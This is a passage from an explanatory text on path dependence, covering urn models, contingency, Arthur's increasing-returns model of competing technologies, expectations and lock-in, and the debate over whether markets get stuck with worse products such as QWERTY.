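To get path dependence without increasing returns, he starts with one ball each of red, maroon, green and brown. Drawing red adds a maroon ball and drawing maroon adds a red one, and green and brown work the same way. Drawing a colour therefore makes it less likely to be drawn next, so that red, for example, falls from 1/4 to 1/5. But someone who could not tell red from maroon, or green from brown, would see Pólya's urn starting with two balls of each colour. Red and maroon together may end up as 80 percent of the urn in one run and 30 percent in another.

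Page uses an urn to show that increasing returns can lead to a single long-run outcome. It starts with one maroon ball and two brown ones. A maroon draw adds one ball of each colour, and a brown draw in period *t* adds 2*t* brown balls. Each colour's share rises when it is drawn. A first maroon draw raises maroon from 1/3 to 2/5, and a first brown draw raises brown from 2/3 to 4/5. But a brown draw adds more balls with every period, and brown's share approaches 100 percent with probability 1. Page thinks that petrol cars beat steam and electric ones for a similar reason. All three became better or cheaper as more people used them, but petrol's advantages grew much faster, and he expects that petrol would win almost any rerun. Nobody can rerun that history, so the example illustrates the logic but doesn't prove that petrol was so likely to win.

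These results are consistent with Soulé's theorem that a smooth system with two nondegenerate equilibria must contain a positive circuit. The four-colour urn contains one because red promotes maroon and maroon promotes red. Page's definition of increasing returns excludes this circuit because it covers only colours that promote themselves directly. The brown and maroon urn is also consistent with the theorem, which does not imply that positive feedback always produces several equilibria.

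One of Page's footnotes gives a harder case. An urn starts with ten red and ten blue balls, and each of the first 19 draws permanently removes a ball. After that, the last ball is drawn and put back forever. Each red draw makes red less likely next time, so the feedback is negative, yet half of all runs end with red forever and half with blue. Soulé's theorem does not apply because the draws are random, the balls are whole units, and the rule changes after the 19th draw. The urn's outcome lasts because nothing further can happen, and no force would restore it after a disturbance. The theorem covers systems where history has lasting effects because a rule keeps operating and holds the system near one of several separate states.

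Page argues that *negative externalities*, the harm that one choice does to the value of others, are the real source of path dependence. Suppose two keyboard layouts cost $5 each, a salesperson offers them to five people in random order, and anyone may buy both. If buyer *i* values a layout at 2*i* dollars plus $2 for each copy of it already sold, everybody eventually owns both, whatever the order. If buyer *i* instead values it at 2*i* dollars minus $2 for each copy of the rival sold, the outcome depends on the order. When buyers 5 and 4 both start by buying the first layout, buyer 3 does the same and the second never sells. When buyer 4 starts with the second layout instead, the market can end with one copy of the first and two of the second.

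The two layouts in the second case form a positive circuit, like the two genes that repress each other. Page's emphasis on harm to rivals is therefore consistent with Soulé's theorem. It also brings his view closer to that of the encyclopedia article *Path Dependence*, which finds some form of positive feedback in most or all concise arguments about path dependence. Page notes that if each person could buy only one keyboard, the benefits of joining other users would be enough to make the order matter, but he counts that limit as a negative externality too.

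### Three meanings of contingency

Path dependence is a property of a process, while writers usually apply *contingency* to a particular event or outcome. Ballinger (2008), in *Classifying Contingency in the Social Sciences*, found eight uses of the word, including chance, free will, chaos and the meeting of unrelated causes. A claim that an outcome was contingent may mean that it could have been otherwise, that nobody could have predicted it, or that it depended on a small cause.

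Whether an outcome could have been predicted is a separate question from whether it could have been different. Someone who has not computed the millionth digit of π cannot predict it, but it could not have been a different digit. Conversely, when Kipping and Pope dropped a seed crystal into a sodium chlorate solution, anyone who knew the seed's handedness could predict the handedness of the crystals that formed, though a seed of the other hand would have reversed it.

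An outcome's dependence on an earlier event also does not show that things could have gone differently. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined rewinding the history of life and letting it run again, and expected a very different result. He sometimes had the second run begin from exactly the same conditions and sometimes from slightly altered ones. Wong, in *Evolutionary Contingency as Non-Trivial Objective Probability*, credits the philosopher John Beatty with separating the idea that the same start can lead to different outcomes from the idea that the outcome depends causally on what came before.

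Wong argues that causal dependence alone leaves open whether an outcome was inevitable. If every train from London to Paris passes through Lille, arriving in Paris depends on having passed through Lille. But if the signs are clear and the trains reliable, a passenger for Paris may still be nearly certain to get there. On Gould's account, all modern vertebrates descend from the Cambrian animal *Pikaia*. They would then depend on its survival, but they are contingent only if that survival was uncertain. Gould held that the extinctions of the time worked like a lottery, but Wong notes that Gould's book *Wonderful Life* gives no explicit justification for this.

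Wong therefore defines contingency by probability. An outcome is contingent within a stated range of circumstances if its probability there is neither 0 nor 1, and that probability gives the degree of contingency. In the two-valley system with *r* = 1, *σ* = 0.1 and a bias of 0.1, about 8 percent of runs that start at zero go to the less favoured valley. If the range also included an equal number of runs with the opposite bias, 50 percent of all runs would go to that valley, so a claim of contingency is incomplete unless it specifies the range.

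Whether an event is contingent is also separate from what effect it has. *The Logic of Critical Event Analysis* defines a critical event as one that is both contingent and causally important for an outcome in a particular case, so a coin toss that affects nothing is contingent but not critical.

### Small events and the observer

In his island example, Arthur defined small events as events outside the observer's knowledge, whatever their size. He called this treatment of chance the Laplacian position, after the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. It allows an outcome to be contingent even in a fully deterministic world. In Arthur's model of two competing technologies, the observer knows all the buyers' preferences and payoffs but not when each person will buy, so to the observer the order of buyers looks like a series of coin tosses.

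Ballinger describes similar cases in which separate chains of causes meet. A hunter with excellent aim misses a buck because a breeze has just blown a branch into the bullet's path. The breeze and the branch each had causes, but the hunter knew of neither. The historian J. B. Bury thought that some of these events are purer contingencies than others. The young Napoleon's death by meteorite would have been a pure contingency, but his murder by an assassin who hated his policies would not, because those policies were also part of what made his death important.

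Wong, by contrast, argues that contingency concerns how evolution behaves, whatever anyone knows about it. The two views are compatible once the observer's description is explicit. If the description is "a stirred solution of sodium chlorate at 25 °C", the share of such beakers that produce mostly left-handed crystals is a fact about the beakers and does not depend on opinion. If the description also includes whether the first crystal is left- or right-handed, that share changes, and the result may no longer be contingent. Arthur's definition determines what the description leaves out, and Wong's probability measures how much the omission matters.

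### Hard cases

Chaos is the idea that critics most readily confuse with path dependence. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis called the two related, which David says is incorrect. A standard chaotic rule replaces a number *x* between 0 and 1 by 4*x*(1 − *x*) at each step. Two starting values that differ by one millionth have no visible relation after about 20 steps, because the gap doubles on average each time. But from almost any start, *x* spends about 20 percent of its time below 0.1 and another 20 percent above 0.9. In *The Grip of History and the Scope for Novelty*, Castaldi and Dosi describe chaotic paths as unpredictable in the long term but with a characteristic structure.

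In a chaotic process with one attractor, tiny differences in the starting value change the value at step 1,000, so that value is unpredictable in practice. The long-run pattern, however, is the same from nearly every start. In Page's terms, the process has outcome dependence without equilibrium dependence. A chaotic system can also have several attractors, and then its long-run pattern depends on where it starts.

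Page also distinguishes deterministic systems, in which the start fixes everything that follows, from cases in which an early random event may only shift later probabilities. Under the common law, for example, early rulings shape the law without determining it, because judges give weight to past decisions but sometimes overturn them.

Without noise, the model lake is deterministic and not chaotic, and its starting concentration of phosphorus completely determines which of its two stable states it reaches. Castaldi and Dosi define path dependence broadly enough to include this, as dependence on previous states back to the initial conditions. David's positive definition concerns random processes, in which events along the way alter the odds. The lake has no such events, so "dependence on the start" describes it better. But whether something counts as an event along the way depends on the chosen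 starting date. If a spill raised the concentration past the threshold last year, the spill is a decisive event in a history that begins two years ago, but only part of the initial condition in one that begins this year.

A system can also have a continuous range of equilibria, with a *conserved quantity*, a number that stays constant as the system changes, determining which one it reaches. Benito-Andrés, de Miguel-Arribas and Gracia-Lázaro (2026), in *Competition between evidence-based and alternative medical paradigms in non-infectious diseases*, modelled a population divided between two kinds of treatment. Let *M* be the share of people who favour evidence-based medicine, and let *I*ₘ and *I*ₐ be the fractions of the population that are ill under evidence-based and alternative treatment. People respond to *changes* in illness, with strengths *r*ₘ and *r*ₐ, so they stop switching once illness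 levels off. Any value of *M* can then last. The quantity

*C* = ln(*M*/(1 − *M*)) + *r*ₘ*I*ₘ − *r*ₐ*I*ₐ

never changes unless something outside the model intervenes, and each value of *C* corresponds to exactly one final share.

In one version of the model, with *r*ₘ = 1 and *r*ₐ = 3, a population that starts evenly split between the treatments with nobody ill ends with about 60 percent favouring evidence-based medicine. If 90 percent are ill at the start, half of them under each treatment, the final share is about 43 percent. A temporary rise in the rate of illness disturbs the shares but leaves *C* unchanged, so the final share stays the same. A temporary campaign that moves people directly from one treatment to the other changes *C*, and at the 60 percent equilibrium about three quarters of a small, sudden shift of this kind would be permanent.

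Without outside events, this system's final state depends only on its starting state, like the lake's. Some temporary outside events change that final state permanently, which makes the system path dependent. But it has no threshold, because a small event has a small effect, and no lock-in, because an opposite campaign can undo that effect. David likewise holds in *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics* that path-dependent models differ in how predictable they are and in whether they lock in.

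A large early cause can have lasting effects, and these are less puzzling than the lasting effects of a small one. Ballinger notes that biologists often present the asteroid that ended the dinosaurs as a prime example of contingency. The asteroid was enormous, but it was "small" in Arthur's sense to an observer who knew only about life on Earth, because it lay outside that observer's model. An observer who tracked asteroids could have predicted it. The later history of life depended on the impact in either case. Positive feedback isn't needed to explain why a huge collision had huge consequences, but something must still explain why those consequences lasted.

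Organisation theorists make a similar distinction. Sydow, Schreyögg and Koch (2020), in *On the Theory of Organizational Path Dependence*, separate path dependence from *imprinting*, in which organisations keep features they took from their surroundings at their founding. They use "path" only where self-reinforcement builds up the persistence, and regard an early choice as important only if it sets off that process. This definition is narrower than David's, which does not depend on the mechanism. It would exclude the urn that runs out of balls.

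### Can a single history show contingency?

Vergne argues in *Chance and necessity revisited* that nobody can establish contingency from one observed history. The choices of successive buyers can be written as a string of 0s and 1s. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin defined a string as random if no computer program much shorter than the string can produce it. By this definition, twenty purchases of the same product in a row are far from random, because a very short program can print twenty 1s. Yet Arthur's theory attributes such a sequence to chance. In most cases, it is also impossible to prove that a string is random, because that requires showing that no much shorter program can produce it.

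Vergne's other argument is that two distinct products always differ in some property, so a critic can always suggest that this difference, and not chance, gave the winner its early lead. With only five differences, a statistical test that allows for interactions between pairs needs 15 variables, and the records of a single case rarely contain enough information for that. Vergne expects disputes over real cases to continue until the historical data run out. He also has doubts about the "long run", because people choose its length after they know the result. The VHS videocassette beat its rival, Betamax, but then gave way to DVDs, so the long-run winner depends on the period chosen.

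The argument from strings fails where feedback is strong. In the urn whose weights grow with the square of the number of balls, each colour is equally likely on the first draw, and in more than half of all runs every later ball has the same colour as the first. One chance event at the start can therefore produce a long string of identical choices. The string's regularity shows only that the later choices were not independent of that event.

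The argument from differences also has a weak step, because two options can differ without the difference determining which one wins. Left-handed and right-handed crystals differ, but in Kondepudi's 32 stirred beakers each hand predominated about equally often. The chemists needed many beakers to find this out. With only one, they could have credited the winning hand with a hidden advantage, just as the islanders might credit their side of the road with one.

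Arthur's definition makes the task easier because it requires only that the general description leave an event open, not proof that the event was random in any ultimate sense. But a factor missing from the description may vary from run to run, like the dog on the island's road, or be present in every run, like a seller with a consistently better strategy. Only a factor that varies makes the outcome contingent, and we cannot tell from one history which kind it was.

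Sydow and colleagues place less weight on the initial event and more on the process that follows. A researcher can often document self-reinforcement within a single case, for example by showing that each firm that adopted a rule made it more useful to the next. This is evidence that a lead would grow, but not that another option could have taken the lead. In Page's maroon and brown urn, both colours reinforce themselves, yet brown always wins.

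Castaldi and Dosi accept that social scientists and biologists usually see only one of the histories that could have followed from the same starting conditions. They still defend asking what would have happened otherwise, using detailed case studies, comparisons between firms and countries, and statistical tests on economic data. Comparisons are more useful the more alike the cases were at the start, because different starting conditions may explain why two countries end up with different institutions.

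Researchers can answer the objection about the long run more simply, by choosing the period before looking at the outcome. They can determine whether a videocassette format dominated for ten years even if every format eventually disappears. Vergne himself recommends computer simulations and laboratory experiments, in which researchers set the time span in advance and know which events are random. They can repeat the process with new random numbers or new participants and count how often each outcome occurs.

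## Lock-in when products compete for market share

In Arthur's model of two competing technologies, the same kinds of buyers arrive in a different order in each run. A short calculation shows how often each technology wins. The model assumes increasing returns, which can arise in real markets.

### Where increasing returns come from

A producer pays a *fixed cost* once, however much it sells. If a program costs $1 million to write and $10 a copy to distribute and support, each copy costs $110 on average at 10,000 sales and $20 at 100,000. A producer who gets ahead can therefore cut its price and attract still more buyers. Arthur describes a similar effect in freight. The more goods a railway carries, the less it costs to move each ton, so every customer who switches from road to rail makes rail cheaper for the next. If road and rail start with similar costs, a well-timed lobbying campaign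 or a new industrial region could determine which one dominates, and the outcome could differ between countries.

*Learning by using* improves a product as people gain experience with it. Supersonic aircraft, for example, improved rapidly once actual designs had flown.

*Network effects* make a product more useful to each user as others adopt it. The encyclopedia article *Path Dependence* gives the example of railway gauge, the distance between the rails. A gauge is more valuable to a railway when more of the connecting lines use it. Learning mostly helps later buyers, who get the improved version, but a new member of a network also helps existing members.

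*Expectations* matter for anything a buyer will keep for years, because the benefit depends on how many people will use it later. A belief that a product will win becomes a reason to buy it. Expectations have this effect only if one of the other sources is present, because a forecast of how many people will use a product is a reason to choose it only if the product's value depends on that number.

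Popularity can also raise costs. Hydroelectric power has *diminishing returns*, becoming more expensive as it spreads because builders use the best dam sites first.

Economists knew about increasing returns long before Arthur. Arrow (1994), in *Foreword by Kenneth J. Arrow to Arthur's book*, recalls that Adam Smith used them to explain specialisation and growth. Smith's English successors dropped the idea because their theory of competition worked rigorously only with constant returns. Alfred Marshall later saw that if several firms' costs fall as they grow, one firm eventually takes the whole market, but he could say only that it would be "whichever firm first gets a good start". Arthur modelled how a competitor gets that start. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *Increasing Returns*, four leading journals rejected his 1983 paper over a six-year period before the *Economic Journal* published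 it. Page, in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In*, credits the paper with showing that markets choose the best technology only under certain conditions.

### Two kinds of buyer

In the model, technologies A and B compete to replace an obsolete one. Buyers come to the market one at a time, when their old equipment wears out. Each must choose A or B at once and keep it. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B, and to an observer each new buyer is equally likely to be either type.

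Let *n*ᴬ and *n*ᴮ be the numbers who have already bought A and B, and suppose the payoffs are as follows:

| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer who prefers A | 10 + 0.1*n*ᴬ | 8 + 0.1*n*ᴮ |
| Buyer who prefers B | 8 + 0.1*n*ᴬ | 10 + 0.1*n*ᴮ |

Let *d* = *n*ᴬ − *n*ᴮ be A's lead. A buyer who prefers B chooses A only if *d* is greater than 20. At exactly 20, the two payoffs are equal and the buyer takes B. Once A leads by 21, both kinds of buyer choose A, so its lead keeps growing and nobody buys B again. The same happens in reverse once B leads by 21.

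While the lead is between −20 and 20, all buyers take the technology they naturally prefer. The lead therefore follows a *random walk*, going up or down by one with equal probability, and chance alone determines which threshold the market reaches. Within this range, the feedback raises everyone's payoff without changing anyone's choice. In the landscape picture, the ground is flat between the two thresholds and falls away steeply on either side.

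The walk is certain to reach an edge eventually, and by symmetry each technology wins half of all runs. If the lead is *d*, the next buyer changes its square to (*d* + 1)² or (*d* − 1)² with equal probability. The average of these is *d*² + 1, so the square grows by one per buyer on average. The walk stops when the square reaches 21² = 441, so lock-in takes 441 buyers on average. Half of all runs lock in by about the 334th buyer, but one in ten takes more than 900.

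A market that locks in to A after exactly 441 buyers has 231 users of A and 210 of B. The split is still close, at 52 to 48 percent, but every later buyer chooses A. By the 4,410th buyer, A's share has reached 95 percent.

Occasional purchases of the trailing technology hardly weaken lock-in. Suppose that after lock-in 1 percent of buyers choose it for reasons outside the model. The chance that the lead ever falls from 21 to 20 is about 1 percent, and the chance that it ever falls from 30 to 20 is about one in 10²⁰. Unlike a ball in a valley that is shaken at random, the market becomes harder to dislodge the longer it has been locked in, because the lead keeps growing.

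### Stronger feedback leaves more to chance

Now suppose that 55 percent of buyers prefer A. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an online appendix that treats the model as a gambler's game, gives the odds for this case. Each buyer raises A's lead with probability 0.55 and lowers it with probability 0.45, so the lead tends upward.

The quantity (9/11)ᵈ, where 9/11 is 0.45 divided by 0.55, stays the same on average from one buyer to the next. It equals 1 at the start, when *d* is 0. At the end it is about 0.015 if A has won and about 67.6 if B has won. The average of these two values, weighted by their probabilities, must still be 1, so A wins with probability 0.985. The product that a modest majority of buyers prefers therefore almost always wins.

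If each earlier adopter adds 1 to the payoff instead of 0.1, buyers abandon their natural preference once the other product leads by 3 adopters. The final values of the same quantity are then about 0.55 and 1.83, and A wins only 65 percent of the time.

| Gain per earlier adopter | Lead that locks the market | Average number of buyers before lock-in, if half prefer A | A's chance of winning, if 55% prefer A |
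|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 21 | 441 | 98.5% |
| 0.2 | 11 | 121 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 25 | 73% |
| 1 | 3 | 9 | 65% |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 55% |

With weak feedback, the market locks in only after a few hundred purchases, enough for a 55 percent majority to show up reliably. With strong feedback, it locks in after a handful. In the last row, the first purchase locks in the market, so A's chance of winning is the chance that the first buyer prefers A. Stronger natural preferences, unlike stronger feedback, delay lock-in. If buyers' payoffs were 10 and 6 instead of 10 and 8, the market would need a lead of 41 rather than 21 to lock in.

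### Constant, diminishing and increasing returns

Arthur compared three versions of the model on four properties. The outcome is *predictable* if an observer can forecast market shares with an error that shrinks to zero. It is *flexible* if a small change in payoffs can always alter some later purchases. It is *ergodic* if the order in which buyers arrive does not affect the final shares. It is *path-efficient* if buyers never pass up options that would have given them higher payoffs.

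| Returns | Predictable | Flexible | Ergodic | Path-efficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Diminishing | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Increasing | no | no | no | not necessarily |

With constant returns, the payoffs stay at 10 and 8, and everybody always buys what they prefer. The lead fluctuates without limit, but its typical size grows only as the square root of the number of buyers. After 10,000 buyers it is typically about 100, which leaves the shares within about half a percentage point of an even split. The outcome is inflexible because a subsidy of 0.1 changes nobody's choice when the gap between the two options is 2.

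With diminishing returns, suppose each earlier adopter of a product reduces its value to later buyers by 0.1. Once A leads by 21 adopters, both kinds of buyer choose B, so the lead shrinks. After 10,000 buyers, the shares are within about 0.1 percentage point of an even split, whatever order the buyers arrive in. A small subsidy changes the size of the lead at which buyers switch products, so it always affects some later purchases.

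With increasing returns, a subsidy's effect depends on when it comes. Suppose a government adds 0.5 to the payoff from B from the start. Buyers who prefer A now switch to B when B leads by 16, and buyers who prefer B switch to A only when A leads by 26. A's chance of winning is its distance from B's threshold divided by the distance between the two thresholds, which is 16/42, or 38 percent. (The formula printed in *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* for equal numbers of buyers gives B's chance instead.)

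If the government waits until A leads by 100, a subsidy for B below 8 changes no purchases. A subsidy above 12 makes everybody buy B, and after 121 purchases B has locked in and the subsidy can end. Arthur warns that a government trying to keep both options in use, such as road and rail, therefore has only a narrow range of subsidies between those that have no effect and those that reverse the monopoly.

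Path-efficiency does not depend on chance. Suppose all buyers are alike, and product A is worth 10 plus 0.01 for each earlier adopter, while B is worth 8 plus 0.1 for each earlier adopter. The first buyer chooses A, which makes A more attractive to the second, and every later buyer also chooses A. After 100 purchases A is worth 11, whereas B would have been worth 18 if the same buyers had chosen it. An observer could have predicted this outcome with certainty.

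### What the result depends on

Arthur's proof that one technology takes the whole market assumes an unlimited supply of buyers. With 100 buyers, only 7 percent of runs would lock in. The proof also assumes returns keep growing. If the gain of 0.1 per adopter stopped after the first 15 adopters, it would add at most 1.5 to either technology's value. That is too little to offset a natural preference worth 2, so both would keep selling indefinitely.

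Lock-in also depends on whether payoffs rise with a technology's number of users or with its market share. Suppose a technology's payoff rises by 10 times its market share, so that buyers who prefer B switch to A when A's share passes 60 percent. If the market starts with no users, the first purchase gives one technology a 100 percent share and locks the market in. If it starts with 100 users of each, the lead needed for a 60 percent share grows faster than the random walk of the actual lead, and the chance that the market ever locks in is less than one in a million.

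Real buyers also have more than two kinds of preference. If the strength of their preferences is spread evenly between a payoff of 2 in favour of A and 2 in favour of B, each additional user of A raises the share of newcomers who choose it. At a lead of 10, three quarters of them buy A. Even a small lead therefore tends to grow, by 5 percent per buyer on average, like a displacement from an unstable equilibrium. But very strong preferences can keep a market divided. Arthur's example is cotton spinning, where ring and mule machines coexisted into the 1920s. The ring worked well only with a narrow range of cotton grades and the mule could handle more, so manufacturers chose according to the cotton they could get.

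The model allows no *strategic pricing* because nobody owns the technologies. An owner would have good reason to cut prices early, since a discount of 0.5 from B's seller would lower A's chance to 38 percent, just as the subsidy does. Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro showed in 1986 that if only one of two rival technologies has an owner willing to invest in it, that technology has an advantage and may win even if it is inferior. Lock-in still happens, but the owner's spending may influence which technology wins more than the order in which customers arrive.

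The model also has no *exit*, since buyers keep what they bought. Bouchaud (2026), in *Non-Equilibrium Economics*, describes a restaurant that people like better when it is full, and whose customers can change their minds at any time. Suppose the most that each person would pay to eat there alone is spread evenly between 0 and 10, and a full room is worth another 20 to everyone. At any price between 10 and 20, a full restaurant stays full and an empty one stays empty. If the owner gradually raises the price from 5, the room stays full up to 20 and then empties. To fill it again, the owner must cut the price below 10.

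This is the same kind of hysteresis as in the *lac* operon, with price in place of the chemical. Customers who are free to leave can still be locked in because each stays for the company of the others, but only until the price passes a limit. Bouchaud points out that a profit-maximising owner will set the price right at that limit, where any further increase empties the room without warning.

### When buyers look ahead

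Buyers in Arthur's model cannot wait, even though each purchase made before theirs would raise their payoff. They also consider only past purchases, not what later buyers will do. Ignoring later buyers is unrealistic for a technical standard, since most of a buyer's benefit may come from people who have not yet chosen.

Suppose the market will have 100 buyers, and each payoff depends on the final number of users instead of the number so far. If everyone expects A to win all 100, a buyer who prefers B would get 8 + 10 = 18 from A and 10 + 0 = 10 from B, so they buy A and the expectation comes true. The same happens if everyone expects B to win all 100. An expected even split also comes true, because everyone then buys their own favourite. All three outcomes are possible from the first purchase, without a random walk or an early lead. An advertisement or a rumour can select one of them if enough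 people think that others believe it.

Arthur expected such beliefs to make markets even more unstable, because an expectation based on little evidence can still be self-fulfilling. His model therefore leaves open whether the past or the expected future selects the outcome.

The economist Paul Krugman answered it in "History versus Expectations" (1991). He considered an economy with two industries, one of which pays higher wages the more workers it has. Moving between industries is costly, and it costs more when many people move at once, so workers weigh future wages as well as present ones. Let *y* be the industry's share of workers minus the share at which the two industries pay equally. Let *q* be the value, in future wages, of working in that industry rather than the other. Then

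d*y*/d*t* = *γq*,  d*q*/d*t* = *iq* − *βy*,

where *γ* is how readily workers move, *β* is how steeply wages rise with the industry's size, and *i* is the interest rate, which measures how much people discount the future.

If *i*² is greater than 4*βγ*, the economy moves steadily away from the balance point on the side where it started, so history alone decides the outcome. If *i*² is less than 4*βγ*, paths spiral outward from the balance point, and from some starting shares the economy can reach either extreme. From those starting shares, the outcome depends on what people expect. Expectations therefore matter if people are patient and can move quickly, and the feedback is strong.

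Suppose the interest rate is 5 percent and each extra 10 percentage points of the workforce raises an industry's wage by 0.5 percent. Suppose also that a gain worth one year's wages leads 5 percent of the workforce to switch industries each year. Then an industry that starts with about 35 to 65 percent of the workers can end with all of them or none. If the same gain led less than 1.25 percent to switch each year, an industry that started with 49 percent would certainly disappear.

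With these numbers, the industry needs almost 50 years to grow from 35 percent to attracting everybody, and it pays less than its rival for about half that time. For the belief to fulfill itself, workers would have to keep moving into the worse-paid industry for decades, each confident that the others would follow. Such confidence is much easier to sustain for a new standard that users can adopt within months.

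People often base their expectations on past events, so history affects outcomes partly through expectations. Bouchaud describes a model he built with the economist Roger Farmer in which the probability of an event depends on how likely people on average think it is. People learn from past events, giving less weight to older ones. The average belief seems to settle at one of several self-consistent values, but occasionally it reverses suddenly. The rate of reversals is proportional to *λ* exp(−*A*/*λ*), where *λ* is how fast people discount the past and *A* is a constant. If *A* is 1, lowering *λ* from 0.1 to 0.05 makes reversals about 44,000 times rarer. The dependence is exponential, as in Kramers' formula, but here the noise comes from people's short memories.

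### Expertise within firms

Increasing returns can also build up inside a single firm. Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Transition*, model firms that find it cheaper to keep innovating in technologies where they have already succeeded. Established firms therefore tend to stay with mature technologies, while young firms, which lack that expertise, are more likely to work on new ones. Young firms also find it harder to borrow, so a credit squeeze early in a technological transition should slow the new technology more than the old one, even if lenders treat both technologies the same.

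The researchers tested this on patents for technologies that reduce carbon emissions. The share of these green patents among patents filed in more than one country rose from just over 4 percent to about 11 percent, stalled after the financial crisis of 2008–2009, and did not pass its earlier peak until 2020. They also compared German firms that depended to different degrees on Commerzbank, a large bank that had cut its lending. As a group, the more dependent firms reduced only their green patenting. Young firms cut green and other patents by similar proportions, while older firms cut neither. Green patents fell because young firms produced a disproportionate share of them.

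This comparison is good evidence for the mechanism because it separates the effect of tight credit from changes in energy prices or climate policy that affected all firms. The size of the effect is less certain. Tight credit accounts for about half of the slowdown in green patenting in the July 2026 draft, but only about a fifth in the abstract by Aghion and colleagues on the London School of Economics website. The green share eventually recovered, so the crisis seems to have delayed the transition rather than locked firms into the old technology. Timing mattered, as it does for Arthur's subsidies. In the model, a crisis five years later would have done about 20 percent less damage to green innovation.

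### Networks with very many stable outcomes

A contest between two products can lock in to only two outcomes, but when firms choose their suppliers, the number of stable outcomes may be astronomical. Colon and Bouchaud's *The Radical Complexity of Rewiring Supplier-Buyer Networks* simulates economies in which firms take turns considering whether to replace one supplier with another. A firm switches if that raises its profit, and prices and production then adjust throughout the economy. The network is stable when no firm can gain by a single switch.

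The simulation used 100 starting networks, with 100 runs from each. Runs from the same start differed only in the random order in which firms took their turns, just as Arthur's runs differ only in the order of buyers. In networks of more than five firms, two such runs almost always ended in different stable networks. The final networks differed in about 12 percent of their links when firms had two alternative suppliers on average, and in about 23 percent when they had four.

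If each of 50 firms uses four suppliers and has one in reserve, there are 5⁵⁰ possible networks, or about 10³⁵. Colon and Bouchaud expect the number of stable networks to grow exponentially with the number of firms, as in similar physics problems, but they did not derive this. Bouchaud contrasts their result with an earlier proof by Daron Acemoglu and Pablo Azar that a network of this general kind has a single best arrangement, which firms will reach. The proof assumes, among other things, that firms can change any number of suppliers at once and can see the whole network. Bouchaud reports that the proof's result fails if any one of its main assumptions is relaxed. He also stresses that these models show what could happen, and that no data yet clearly confirm them.

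Outcomes that differ widely can still leave households about equally well off. In one simulated network of ten firms, switching suppliers redistributed profits, sometimes sharply, but raised households' welfare by only about 0.1 percent. In about a quarter of runs on similar networks, welfare fell, although every switch had raised the profit of the firm that made it. Stability also depended on firms knowing a great deal about the network. When firms could see no further than their suppliers' suppliers and their customers' customers, they never stopped switching.

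## Whether markets get stuck with a worse product

Some economists claim that a market can get stuck with a product worse than one it passed over. This is a stronger claim than saying that accidents can determine which of several equally good outcomes prevails, such as driving on the left or the right. Getting stuck this way requires that more than one outcome was stable, that accidents determined which one prevailed, that a rejected product was better, and that nobody could have profited by moving everyone to it.

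A technology can win a market by chance without leaving buyers as a group worse off than if its rival had won. In Arthur's model with two kinds of buyer, half prefer each technology, so together they do equally well whichever one wins.

### Who could profit from a switch

Buyers can all choose the worse technology if it is worth more at the start but gains less from each adopter. In Arthur's example, the first ten buyers get 10 from technology A or 4 from technology B, and every ten earlier adopters add 1 to the payoff from A and 3 to the payoff from B. Everyone takes A, because the payoff from B stays at 4 while nobody adopts it. After 90 adoptions the payoff from A is 19, whereas the payoff from B would have been 31 after the same number.

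Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), replied that somebody could profit from correcting this mistake. Suppose a firm owns B, nobody owns A, and 100 buyers will arrive in turn. The firm pays each of the first ten buyers 6 to choose B, and each of the next ten 3. The third ten are indifferent, so they need no payment. Each later buyer prefers B, and the firm can charge them the difference in value, which rises from 3 for the fourth group of ten to 21 for the last. In total, the firm spends 90 and collects 840.

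If A has an owner too, both can offer discounts, but B's owner can afford larger ones. Over 100 buyers, A generates payoffs worth 1,450 and B generates 1,750. (Liebowitz and Margolis print 2,090 for B, a figure that includes an eleventh group of ten buyers.)

The opportunity to profit from a switch to B shrinks as A spreads. Once 50 people have bought A, the next buyer gets 15 from it. B's owner would have to spend 260 on the next 40 buyers and would break even only after about 84. If only 50 more buyers are coming, nobody can profit from the switch, but those buyers would be better off with A, which would give them 850 in total, compared with 500 from B.

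The main difficulty for the claim that markets get stuck with a worse product is that if people would gain more from switching than it cost them, somebody should be able to make money by organising the switch. If it would cost them more than they gained, staying put is sensible. A market is therefore stuck with a worse product only if the total gain from switching exceeds the total cost, yet no person or firm can collect enough of the gain to pay for the change.

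Liebowitz and Margolis sort cases of path dependence into three degrees. In *first-degree* path dependence, an early choice lasts but does no harm, like a habit of parting one's hair on the left. In *second-degree* path dependence, the choice later proves worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known that at the time. In *third-degree* path dependence, a better outcome was feasible and somebody had, or could have had, the information to choose it, but the market did not reach it. They argue that only the third degree conflicts with the standard economic view that rational behaviour leads to efficient results, and in 1995 they knew of no convincing example of it.

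In his encyclopedia article *Path Dependence*, the economic historian Douglas Puffert objects that proponents typically give examples of people who could not foresee how their choices would turn out, so the scheme sets aside the cases that interest proponents most. It also leaves out which firm wins, which matters a great deal to the firms even if consumers do equally well. David makes a more basic objection in a passage quoted in a hostile blog post, *In the Church of Path Dependence* (2013). Trading can lead a market to any of many outcomes, depending on its history, even if each outcome is efficient, meaning that nobody could gain without somebody else losing. Path dependence therefore does not imply that markets fail.

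### How QWERTY won

The best-known candidate for a worse product that a market got stuck with is the QWERTY keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) traces it to Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who applied for a typewriter patent in 1867. In his machine, metal bars carrying the letters swung up and struck the paper from below, where the typist could not see the result. Bars struck in quick succession tended to jam. Sholes spent six more years improving the machine and rearranged its alphabetical keyboard by trial and error to reduce the jams. The arms maker Remington took over production in 1873.

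QWERTY's early lead was small. Americans owned little more than 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of the 1880s. Some competing designs had no typebars to jam, and one keyboard, the Ideal, had a single row of ten letters that can spell over 70 percent of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of machines without typebars began offering QWERTY as an option.

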